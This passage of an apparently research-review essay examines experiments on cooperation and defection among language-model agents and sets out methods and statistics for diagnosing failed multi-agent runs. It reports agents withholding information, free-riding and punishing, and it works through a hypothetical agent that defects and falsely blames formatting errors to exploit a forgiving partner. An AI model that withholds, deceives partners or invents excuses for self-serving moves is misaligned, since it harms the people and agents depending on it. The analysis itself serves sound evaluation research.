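Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original game. Two were mentioned earlier, the explicit protocol and the sharing bonus of $1,000 per piece. The third, limited visibility, removed the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' memory of their own private thoughts. The table again shows shares of the ceiling, calculated from the paper's task counts.

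| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 68.5% | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 36.8% | 33.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 30.8% | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 65.2% |

o3's large gain from the bonus supports the view that it had been holding back. A payment for sharing teaches an agent nothing about how to request or submit. But it does more than supply a motive, because it also tells the agent that the designers want sharing, and it may offset a cost that the agent wrongly believes sharing has.

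Surprisingly, the bonus raised o3's pipeline efficiency, from 45 to 77 percent, much more than the share of requests its agents answered, which rose from 60 to 69 percent. The paper defines pipeline efficiency as the share of completable tasks that agents submit, but o3's original 45 percent cannot fit that definition. Ten agents have only 20 open tasks between them, so a group that submitted 34 tasks could have left at most 20 others unsubmitted, and its figure would be at least 63 percent. The measure probably counts each round in which a finished task was waiting. If so, o3 often delayed submitting finished tasks, which helped neither itself nor the group, and it did this much less with the bonus.

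The protocol nearly doubled o3's output without changing any payoff. Perhaps o3 hadn't worked out the best policy, or perhaps the line about sending information made clear that it should share freely. In both cases, a plain instruction reduced a failure that had looked like defiance.

Across the eight models, the remedies distinguish unwilling models from unable ones less clearly than the paper suggests. Yadav and colleagues' decomposition classed GPT-5-mini as limited by cooperation, yet they present its doubled output under the protocol as confirmation that protocols help models with limited competence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose main weakness was asking for information, gained only 6 points from a protocol that told it to ask.

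For o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, limiting visibility helped more than either the protocol or the bonus. The paper suggests that hiding the other agents' revenue made them less competitive. It also gave them less to read, which would help an overloaded agent. Two more runs could separate these effects, one that hid only the revenue board and one that replaced it with irrelevant text of the same length.

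### Runs that would separate overload from withholding

The simplest test for o3-mini is to keep automating requests but limit how many reach an agent at once. If the harness delivered at most three per turn and held the rest for later turns, ten agents could supply 30 pieces a round, enough for about eight tasks at 3.6 pieces each. Perfect play without the cap completes ten tasks a round, so the cap would still allow roughly four fifths of that output. If o3-mini stayed near 17 percent, the cap would not be the reason. Rerunning the script under the same cap would give the exact ceiling.

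Other runs would test different parts of the explanation:

| Change | If the agents can't keep up | If they are holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Merge each turn's automatic requests into one tidy list | Output recovers | Output stays low |
| Automate a quarter, half, then all of the requests | Replies hold up until the load gets too high | A similar share goes unanswered at every load |
| Submit finished tasks automatically | Part of the loss disappears | Most of the loss remains |
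| Show the agent one request and nothing else to do | It sends the piece | It refuses or asks for something in return |

The last of these takes little compute and can use requests from the original logs. If o3-mini sends nearly every requested piece when it sees one request at a time, but misses many of the same requests in a full prompt, it is willing to share but unable to handle the full prompt. Comparing requests with and without an offer in return would show whether the offer affects how often it shares.

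Another way to help an overloaded agent without changing its objective is to give it more room to reason. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it still got 3 of 25 lookups wrong. When they reran the same prompts with eight times the reasoning allowance, it got all 25 right. The sample is small, but the design is good because the information and the goal stayed the same. Researchers could run the same test on o3-mini in Yadav and colleagues' game, with requests automated.

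The condition with automatic replies also needs a control. Automatic replies prevent an agent from withholding information, but they also spare it the work of reading and answering requests, so o3's jump from 17 to 95 percent could partly reflect a lighter workload. The harness could answer every request but still show the agent the request and the reply it would otherwise have had to write. If o3 still reached about 95 percent, reading a crowded inbox would not be what had held it back. The agent could also draft its own reply, which the harness would ignore and send the true one instead. This would restore the work of answering without letting the agent withhold information.

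For o3, adding the sentence "You keep a copy of everything you send" to the prompt might be even more informative. It changes neither the payoffs nor the goal, and it doesn't tell the agent to share. A sharp rise in output would suggest that o3 had been trading because it thought it would lose any information it sent. If its agents still demanded something in return, misreading that rule could no longer explain their behavior.

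## When is the conflict reading right?

A misread rule may explain why o3 withheld information from its colleagues, but some games are much harder to misread. If players put money into a shared pot only once, a selfish player does best by giving nothing, so an empty pot may mean that everyone understood the game. Incompetence is a poor explanation for a failure if more capable models fail more often, the failure benefits the agent that causes it, and changing the incentives fixes it when calculators and reminders do not. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on these conditions.

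### Better reasoners, smaller contributions

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked models to play one round of a game in a group of four. Each player had 100 points to keep or put in a pot, which the game doubled and split evenly. Each 100-point contribution gave 50 points back to the contributor and 50 to each other player. The models also played a prisoner's dilemma. The prompts stated no objective. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials, without and with extended reasoning.

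| Models compared | Shared pot | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model, extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but among the models that were generous to begin with, it fell least in the Claude pair. That pair is the cleanest comparison because it used the same model with reasoning switched off and on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in much besides reasoning.

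Li and Shirado also held the model fixed and varied the number of steps in which GPT-4o had to reason. Its cooperation rate in the shared-pot game fell from 96 percent with one step to 33 percent with fifteen. Longer reasoning is unlikely to have made GPT-4o worse at arithmetic. But in one trial, the last step it wrote for itself was to ensure self-interest, which the prompt had not asked for. The extra reasoning may have given GPT-4o that goal as well as improving its calculation.

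In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. Members of one group could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Either action cost 1 token, but a reward gave the recipient 1 token and a punishment took away 3.

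If all seven agents joined the same group, each contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) to the agent that gave it. But each agent earned 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. Both totals include a separate allowance of 20 tokens for rewards and punishments. In the table, an agent is free-riding if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
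|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The five lowest contributors were all reasoning set-ups, and the four ordinary models all contributed more. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of the headline result. The researchers could afford only one run each of o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview, compared with five of everything else, so the evidence at the high setting is thin.

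Some of the ordinary models' generosity may have been a mistake. One Llama agent justified giving all 20 tokens by saying this would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. It also hoped that other agents would reward it, which is a sensible motive, but in a group of seven the contribution itself would have returned less than 5 tokens to the agent. If a weaker model gives because it overlooks this, a stronger model may give less because it has noticed a conflict of interest that already existed.

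### Good at one round, poor at fifteen

A model can be good at working out the payoffs of a single round and still play a repeated game badly. The o1-mini agents earned 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than if nobody had ever contributed or punished anyone. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, full cooperation would have gained each agent 30 tokens a round instead of 12. A far-sighted selfish agent would have had more reason to build cooperation, but o1-mini's free-riding rose to 90.5 percent. (This was a single run, and free-riding also rose when the multiplier fell, so the size of the change means little.)

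The o3-mini agents on high effort did even worse. Their contributions should have brought them about 47.5 tokens a round, but they got 37. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishments must account for the difference. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total, so the average agent must have spent between two and three a round. The agents were clearly in conflict, but the way they conducted it left them poorer than a group of pure free-riders.

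Liu and colleagues found something similar in agents instructed to maximise their long-term reward. As the history visible to Gemma-3-12B grew from 2 rounds to 80 in a game about trust, its cooperation fell from 51 to 9.5 percent and its reward fell by 40 percent. Across their games, removing the explicit reasoning step often made such declines smaller. More reasoning made some agents less cooperative and worse at their own objective, so a decline in cooperation doesn't show that a model has become better at pursuing its own interests.

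The best evidence against general confusion comes from a control game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game, in which cooperating is the best move for each player whatever the other does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game. They could evidently tell when cooperating was the best move, so careless reading of the payoffs probably doesn't explain their defections in the dilemma. In the dilemma, their cooperation depended mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and some of them systematically defected in the last round, as a competent selfish player would. However, the harmony game doesn't test foresight, because a player can find the best move by looking at one round.

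### Who gains?

In groups that mixed GPT-4o with o1, Li and Shirado found that o1 earned more by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. This looks like competent self-interest, but free-riding works only while someone else contributes. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. (These totals seem to be the group's gain over everyone keeping their points, which could be at most 4 × 100 × 10 = 4,000.) The prompts said only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had little reason to build trust in the first round. It had more reason to by the fifth, having seen the game continue four times.

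Harm to the agent itself doesn't prove a mistake either. Willis and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to write aggressive and cooperative strategies for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. When the two kinds met, the aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round and the cooperative ones 1.55. Two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each. Compared with mutual cooperation, aggression lowered the aggressor's score by almost a point a round, but it lowered the opponent's by more, and the researchers had asked for aggressive strategies.

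The agents' own explanations seem to confirm the conflict reading. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to label such explanations, and it identified free-riding as a reason in 28.3 percent of contribution decisions by agents that defected more over time, compared with 0.1 percent by agents that grew more cooperative.

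But such explanations may be justifications after the fact, and agents that give selfish-sounding reasons don't always act selfishly. For example, the agents that became more cooperative cited payoff maximisation in 84.5 percent of their contribution decisions.

### Changing the incentives

Suppose two players of a prisoner's dilemma get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. They could sign a contract requiring a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. Each player would then earn 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other did. An agent that had defected out of self-interest should now cooperate for the same reason.

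Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this idea with six models in four games that pit a player's own gain against the group's. They told each model to maximise its own points. In some versions, the players could propose contracts, vote on them and decide whether to accept the winning one. In others, they could let a mediator whose rules everyone knew move for them, played the same partner repeatedly, or met new partners whose past moves they could see.

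In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if the others pay it under a contract.

| Version | Average of six models | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| New partners, longer record | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
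| New partners, shorter record | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The Gemini columns are good evidence for conflict. Reasoning barely changed the model's score in the unmodified game, but a contract raised it from near the bottom of the scale to the top. Improving the incentives with contracts and mediators helped GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, much less. It sometimes recognised that one move was best in every case and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

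All the models from 2025 defected consistently in the unmodified game, with or without reasoning, but they were following the prompt's selfish objective. Obedience to the prompt is a weaker explanation in the studies by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, because their prompts named no goal. Even there, a prompt that reports an agent's payoff and asks for the best strategy suggests a goal.

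A contract also makes the game easier. Without one, an agent in a repeated game has to predict how its partner will react over many rounds. With the contract in the example, it only has to see that 2 is more than 1. Tewolde and colleagues report that choosing a move after accepting a contract took the least complex reasoning of any decision. A mediator goes further by making the move for the agent.

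A dummy contract, like the dummy column suggested for Ali's bargaining games, could separate the effect of transferring points from the effect of how the contract is presented. It would spell out what each combination of moves earns but transfer no points. A competent selfish agent would still defect in a one-round game. If cooperation rose, the clearer presentation or the word "contract" would account for part of the original gain.

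The versions with new partners are harder to explain by incentives. In theory, each mechanism can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, although mutual defection is also stable. But the models stayed close to mutual defection when partners changed, and a longer record of other players' behaviour made the results slightly worse. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. An agent might do this because it expects everyone to defect or because it can't use the record.

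The researchers also ran a stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together and neither gains by deserting the other. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag. Mistrust could explain that, but greed can't. The judge that labelled the models' reasoning almost never found an agent citing a misunderstanding of the rules, but an agent that has misunderstood a rule usually doesn't know it and so wouldn't cite it.

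### Strategies written as programs

When a model writes its whole strategy as a program, the program always returns a readable move and counts past rounds correctly. In the current version of their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues used such programs to compare models instructed to act either collectively or selfishly. They ran the programs against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. The table shows how often the programs cooperated.

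| Game | Instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collective | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| | Selfish | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | Collective | 79% | 70% | 91% |
| | Selfish | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| Shared resource | Collective | 51% | 33% | 67% |
| | Selfish | 28% | 12% | 15% |

Claude's cooperation rate in the public-goods game fell by 60 percentage points when the instruction changed from collective to selfish. Parsing or memory failures can't explain the drop, because the programs ran the same way under both instructions. The models also differed under the same instruction. Gemini's typical collective program cooperated only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to requiring just one. This may reflect a difference in disposition or in how the models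 interpret "collective".

A program can still contain a planning error. In the first version of the study, GPT-5 Mini wrote strategies for a game in which half of the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. Some of its programs followed a rota in which, for example, even-numbered players contributed in even rounds. The players couldn't communicate, and the prompt had ruled out such schedules, so the other programs did not follow the rota. The GPT programs then defected to punish them. In a log of moves, this would look like unprovoked hostility, but anyone who read the code could find the mistaken assumption.

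Some models lack the skill to turn an instruction into a strategy. Mistral 7B's programs hardly differed whether the researchers asked for collective or exploitative behaviour, so its cooperation rate is poor evidence of its goal.

### Excusing deliberate defection

A researcher who looks for slips may start to see them where there are none, and so may an agent's partner. In a 2025 study, Willis and colleagues reran the prisoner's dilemma with a 10 percent chance that each move would flip to its opposite. They then simulated populations of 12 players, a third of them initially aggressive, in which strategies that earned more tended to replace the others. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the strategies, criticised them and then revised them, aggression took over 16 percent of populations without random errors and 37 percent with them.

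The researchers suggest that errors can make aggression look accidental. When moves sometimes flip, a player can't be sure that a partner who breaks a run of cooperation meant to, so it has a reason not to retaliate. But errors also reduce what cooperators earn. The payoff when two of Claude's cooperative strategies met fell from 2.86 to 2.05, about what an aggressive strategy earned against a cooperative one (2.02). Aggression may therefore have spread because cooperation had become less rewarding, even if no player mistook aggression for an accident.

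An agent that can send messages could make its own excuses for defecting. Suppose its partner forgives any defection that the agent blames on a formatting error. If the agent defected every tenth round and falsely blamed such an error, it would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 points a round, while its partner would average 2.7. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent would score 200 points more than under full cooperation, and its partner would score 300 fewer. Willis and colleagues' programs could not send messages, so their results do not show whether models would try this.

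The pattern of errors can help expose a false excuse. The random flips in the simulation turned defection into cooperation as readily as the reverse, so an agent is suspect if its claimed slips always produce the more profitable move. Honest errors can also be one-sided, though, since an agent that divides the whole lake by five will always take too much. A better check is whether the error persists when it brings no benefit. In Shi and colleagues' one-round promise games, models broke their word about a quarter as often when it helped nobody as when they could profit without harming the group. Even if all the useless breaches were honest errors, and such errors were equally common in both situations, honest error would explain only about a quarter of the profitable breaches.

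Misdiagnosis also leads to the wrong remedy. Someone who blames an agent's aggression on poor reasoning might ask it to criticise and revise its strategy. When Willis and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.57 points a round against cooperative ones, up from 2.09. Their opponents gained too, because the revised strategies cooperated more. The results for Claude were more worrying, because after revision aggression took over 16 percent of populations without random errors, up from 4 percent.

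Waiting for better models to fix the problem could also do harm. Willis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who copied the model and instruction of more successful peers. In the public-goods game, groups of four ended up at 65 percent of the best possible welfare, but in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over and welfare fell to 4 percent. Tewolde and colleagues applied a similar selection pressure in games with contracts, where it raised the average score from 0.80 to almost 1.

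## How would one diagnose a failed run from start to finish?

In an invented case, a researcher runs the GovSim fishery five times with five copies of one model. The researcher prompts each agent to maximise its own total catch over the run, but doesn't say how long the run will last. In every run, each agent catches 16 tons in the first month, which leaves 20 tons in the lake. The stock doubles to 40, each agent catches 8, and the lake is empty after two months of a possible twelve.

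Greed, bad arithmetic or a faulty harness could each produce this log. The researcher can start with checks that take very little time or compute, and do new runs only if the cause is still unclear.

### Read the replies, then quiz the agents

The five runs contain only 50 catches, so the researcher can read every reply in an afternoon. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some raw transcripts by hand before building automated searches, and fixing problems with the test environment before judging the agent. For larger collections, it suggests sampling runs that hit a token limit or an error.

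Reading the transcripts can also show that agents were unwilling to do a task when they seemed unable to do it. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, models scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises, and the transcripts showed agents declining key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.

In the fishing case, suppose every recorded catch matches the agent's reply, which rules out the harness as the cause. In the first month, most agents write that they are leaving some fish to breed. In the second, several write that they should take their share before the fish run out. The agents may have miscalculated at first and then rushed to take what was left, but their explanations are weak evidence of why they chose 16.

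Next, for the quiz, the researcher sends the 50 original prompts to fresh copies of the model, but instead of requesting a catch, asks how much all five agents can take in total and still have as many fish next month. The right answer is 50 tons in the first month and 20 in the second. Suppose 30 of the 50 answers are right. The model can often do the calculation, but it makes mistakes often enough to ruin a lake, so the cause is still unclear.

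### Compare the run with its ceilings

Scripted players can test the game without any model calls. The lake should last all twelve months if five scripts each take a tenth of the stock, and it should empty at once if all five ask for everything. If it survives the greedy scripts, the game contains no dilemma. One greedy script would have exposed the problem in *Same Method, Different Task*, where the code always restored an empty stock to 30 units. A random player, which Xie and colleagues include among their baselines, is also useful. If the model's lake lasts no longer than the random player's, the model's planning is not helping.

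Measuring the instructed-cooperation ceiling, where the prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total catch, takes more computation because it requires five new runs with up to 300 catches and the discussions between them. The lake might last only 3 months even with that instruction.

That suggests a capability failure, but the original agents might have overfished even if they had known the safe catch. Only a run in which selfish agents know the safe catch can test this.

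### Cross the objective with the aid

The full experiment has four versions of the game, combining a selfish or group objective with help or no help. The selfish and group prompts differ only in whose catch the agent should maximise. In the aided versions, the prompt states the sustainability threshold each month, for example "a total catch of 50 tons leaves next month's stock unchanged". The unaided versions include an irrelevant fact of the same length as a control.

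Let S₀ and S₁ be the average number of months that selfish agents keep the lake alive without and with the aid, and let G₀ and G₁ be the same averages for agents serving the group. Then:

effect of the aid = ½[(S₁ − S₀) + (G₁ − G₀)]

effect of the objective = ½[(G₀ − S₀) + (G₁ − S₁)]

interaction = (G₁ − G₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

Each of the first two formulas averages the effect of one change over both settings of the other. The interaction is how many more months the aid adds for agents serving the group than for selfish ones. The table applies the formulas to four invented sets of results.

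| Pattern | Selfish, no aid | Selfish, aid | Group, no aid | Group, aid | Effect of aid | Effect of objective | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Conflict | 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Both changes needed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Either change enough | 2 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 5 | −8 |

In the capability pattern, selfish agents last seven months longer when they know the threshold, even though their objective is the same. Some conflict may remain, because agents that know the threshold last another three months when they serve the group instead of themselves.

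In the conflict pattern, knowing the threshold doesn't help selfish agents, while giving them a new objective adds nine months without any help. The conflicting goals came from the prompt.

When both changes are needed, the failure has two causes. The agents would take more than the safe catch even if they knew it, because they are selfish, and they would overfish even if they wanted to protect the lake, because they don't know how much to leave. Either problem is enough to empty the lake, so fixing only one has almost no effect.

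Assigning each cause a percentage of the blame is misleading here because the percentages depend on which change the researcher makes first. The two changes together add ten months. If the researcher introduces the aid first, it adds nothing, and the new objective then adds all ten. If the researcher changes the objective first, that adds one month, and the aid then adds nine. The share of the failure blamed on poor calculation is therefore either 0 or 90 percent. Averaging the two orders gives 45 percent, but no experiment in the table shows the aid adding 4.5 months.

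The averages also don't distinguish the last two patterns, but the interaction does. When either change is enough, each has an average effect of 5 months, close to the 4.5 and 5.5 in the row above. A developer has to fix both problems in the row above, but needs only the easier fix when either is enough.

A researcher who changes one thing at a time would skip the version with both changes. In the third pattern, that leaves results of 2, 2 and 3 months, which suggest that neither the aid nor the objective matters. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) acknowledge this limit in *ODD+LLM*, where they rebuilt a published simulation of agents trying to settle on a shared name and varied six design choices one at a time. Testing every combination would have taken 64 versions instead of 8, so they could not tell whether any of the choices interact.

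Measuring survival in months can distort the interaction because no run can score more than 12. If the aid alone brings a group to 11 months, a second improvement can add only one more, however much it helps. The researcher should therefore also compare how far each catch was from the safe share. This would also reveal excessive caution, which a survival score does not measure.

The wording of the prompts may matter as much as either change. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*) changed the format of a player's description but not its content. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point. Testing a second wording of each objective would show whether a pattern depends on the phrasing.

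The researcher should settle the wording on practice runs, then write down what each explanation predicts for the four versions before starting the real runs. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, supports both steps. It describes tuning a test on the data used for the final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

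### How many runs are enough?

Five runs per condition is a common choice, but it is usually too few to tell the patterns apart. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* ran each model five times in each main condition, and *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses five runs unless otherwise stated.

Suppose none of five runs lasts the full year. The true survival rate could still be well above zero. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95 percent interval is the rate *p* at which five failures in a row would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

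(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.52.

Zero survivals in five is therefore compatible with a group that survives about half the time. The upper limit on the survival rate drops to 31 percent with ten failures out of ten, and to 12 percent with thirty out of thirty.

The usual textbook error bar would have zero width in all three cases, as if the rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such error bars are usually too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives an upper limit of 43 percent for zero in five. They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide.

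Suppose that none of five runs survives without the aid and three of five survive with it. If the aid made no difference, the three surviving runs would be equally likely to be any three of the ten. The chance that all three would be aided runs is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12. Adding the equally extreme opposite result, as Fisher's exact test does, gives *p* = 1/6, or about 0.17. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance. With twice as many runs and the same survival rates, 0 of 10 against 6 of 10, *p* is about 0.01.

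Five runs are even less informative when a study tests many outcomes. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), all five runs under one set of rules scored better than all five under another on several measures. The *p*-value for each of these measures was 0.0079, the lowest its test could give with five runs per group, but correcting for 15 comparisons raises it to about 0.12.

The interaction needs the most runs because it combines four noisy averages without halving the result. If survival has a standard deviation of *σ* months and each version has *n* runs, the standard error is *σ*/√*n* for the effect of the aid and 2*σ*/√*n* for the interaction. With a standard deviation of 3 months, five runs per version give the interaction a 95 percent margin of almost 6 months either way. Five runs could detect the interaction of 9 in the third pattern, but could not distinguish the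 2 in the first from zero. Twenty runs would cut the margin to under 3 months. (These margins are rough, since survival times bunch at the twelve-month limit.)

### Pairs of runs and rounds within a run

Using the same seeds in all four versions can make comparisons more precise without adding runs. A seed is a number that fixes a simulation's random draws, such as who speaks first or who gets the fish when requests exceed the stock. Paired runs share the same draws, so some of the luck cancels out when their results are compared. If the results each have variance *σ*² and a correlation of *r*, pairing reduces the variance of their difference from 2*σ*² to 2*σ*²(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of runs.

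The correlation may be much lower in a fishery, where little is random except the model's own answers, and a seed does not necessarily fix those. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, could reproduce the simulated world from a seed but not the model's exact output, so it bases its claims on comparisons across seeds and never on a single run. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* warns that even with the model's random variation turned off, an answer can depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch.

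For a yes-or-no outcome, only pairs whose two runs ended differently help show which version is better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, 12 pairs of fishery runs avoided both collapse and starvation only with law-making, and 3 did so only without it. This gives *p* = 0.035, or 0.21 after correction for six tests. With five pairs that all favour the same version, *p* = 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so pairing can't make a five-seed study of survival significant at 0.05, however large the effect.

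It may seem that each run supplies plenty of data, since five agents fishing for twelve months make 60 catches. But those catches are not independent. If the agents overfish in March, they all face a smaller stock in April, and they all read the same discussion. When *m* catches in a run have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

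independent catches. With *ρ* = 0.2, the 60 catches are worth fewer than 5, and all 300 catches from five full runs are worth about 23.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that learning within a game breaks the assumption of independent rounds in one of their estimates. Statistical corrections for grouped data exist, but Bowyer and colleagues found the standard one unreliable in small samples. The simplest solution is to calculate one number for each run and treat that as the observation, as Ye and colleagues did with 30 runs per condition.

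### What should the researcher disclose?

Other people can check the diagnosis only if they can see how the harness, the prompts and the replies produced the result. In the fishing case, the researcher should publish at least the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Replaced moves | The default catch, and how many catches the harness replaced in each version and month |
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, including the aid and the irrelevant fact |
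| Horizon | That runs stop after twelve months, and that the agents did not know this |
| Objective | The exact wording of the selfish and group goals |
| Raw transcripts | Every reply before parsing, with retries, discussions and quiz answers |

*ODD+LLM* offers the closest published checklist for simulations with several agents. A study that follows it reports the verbatim prompts, the parser, the rules for valid answers, the number of retries, what happens after a final failure and how often that occurs. The study also reports the number of runs and the unit over which it measures variation. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations, including GovSim, and found that 93 percent did not report how often parsing failed. Only one person scored the papers, so the exact figure is uncertain.

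An experiment by Downes and colleagues shows why the full prompt matters. The original study had told the model to answer as an outside observer, not as a player. When they dropped that instruction, the share of runs that settled on one particular name rose from 35 to 100 percent.

Official guidance is more general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, along with the model version and settings. Its guidance formally excludes tests of agents and of propensities, but says many of the practices also apply to agents. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's ISED asks for system and user prompts, and for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. If another model judges the agents' reasoning, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026)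 would also log the judge's input, scoring guide and decision (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*).

The horizon needs its own entry because a prompt shows only what the agents knew about it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first release misstated what the players knew, and it also described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, when every game lasted 15. Finding the error about length required the game records or the code.
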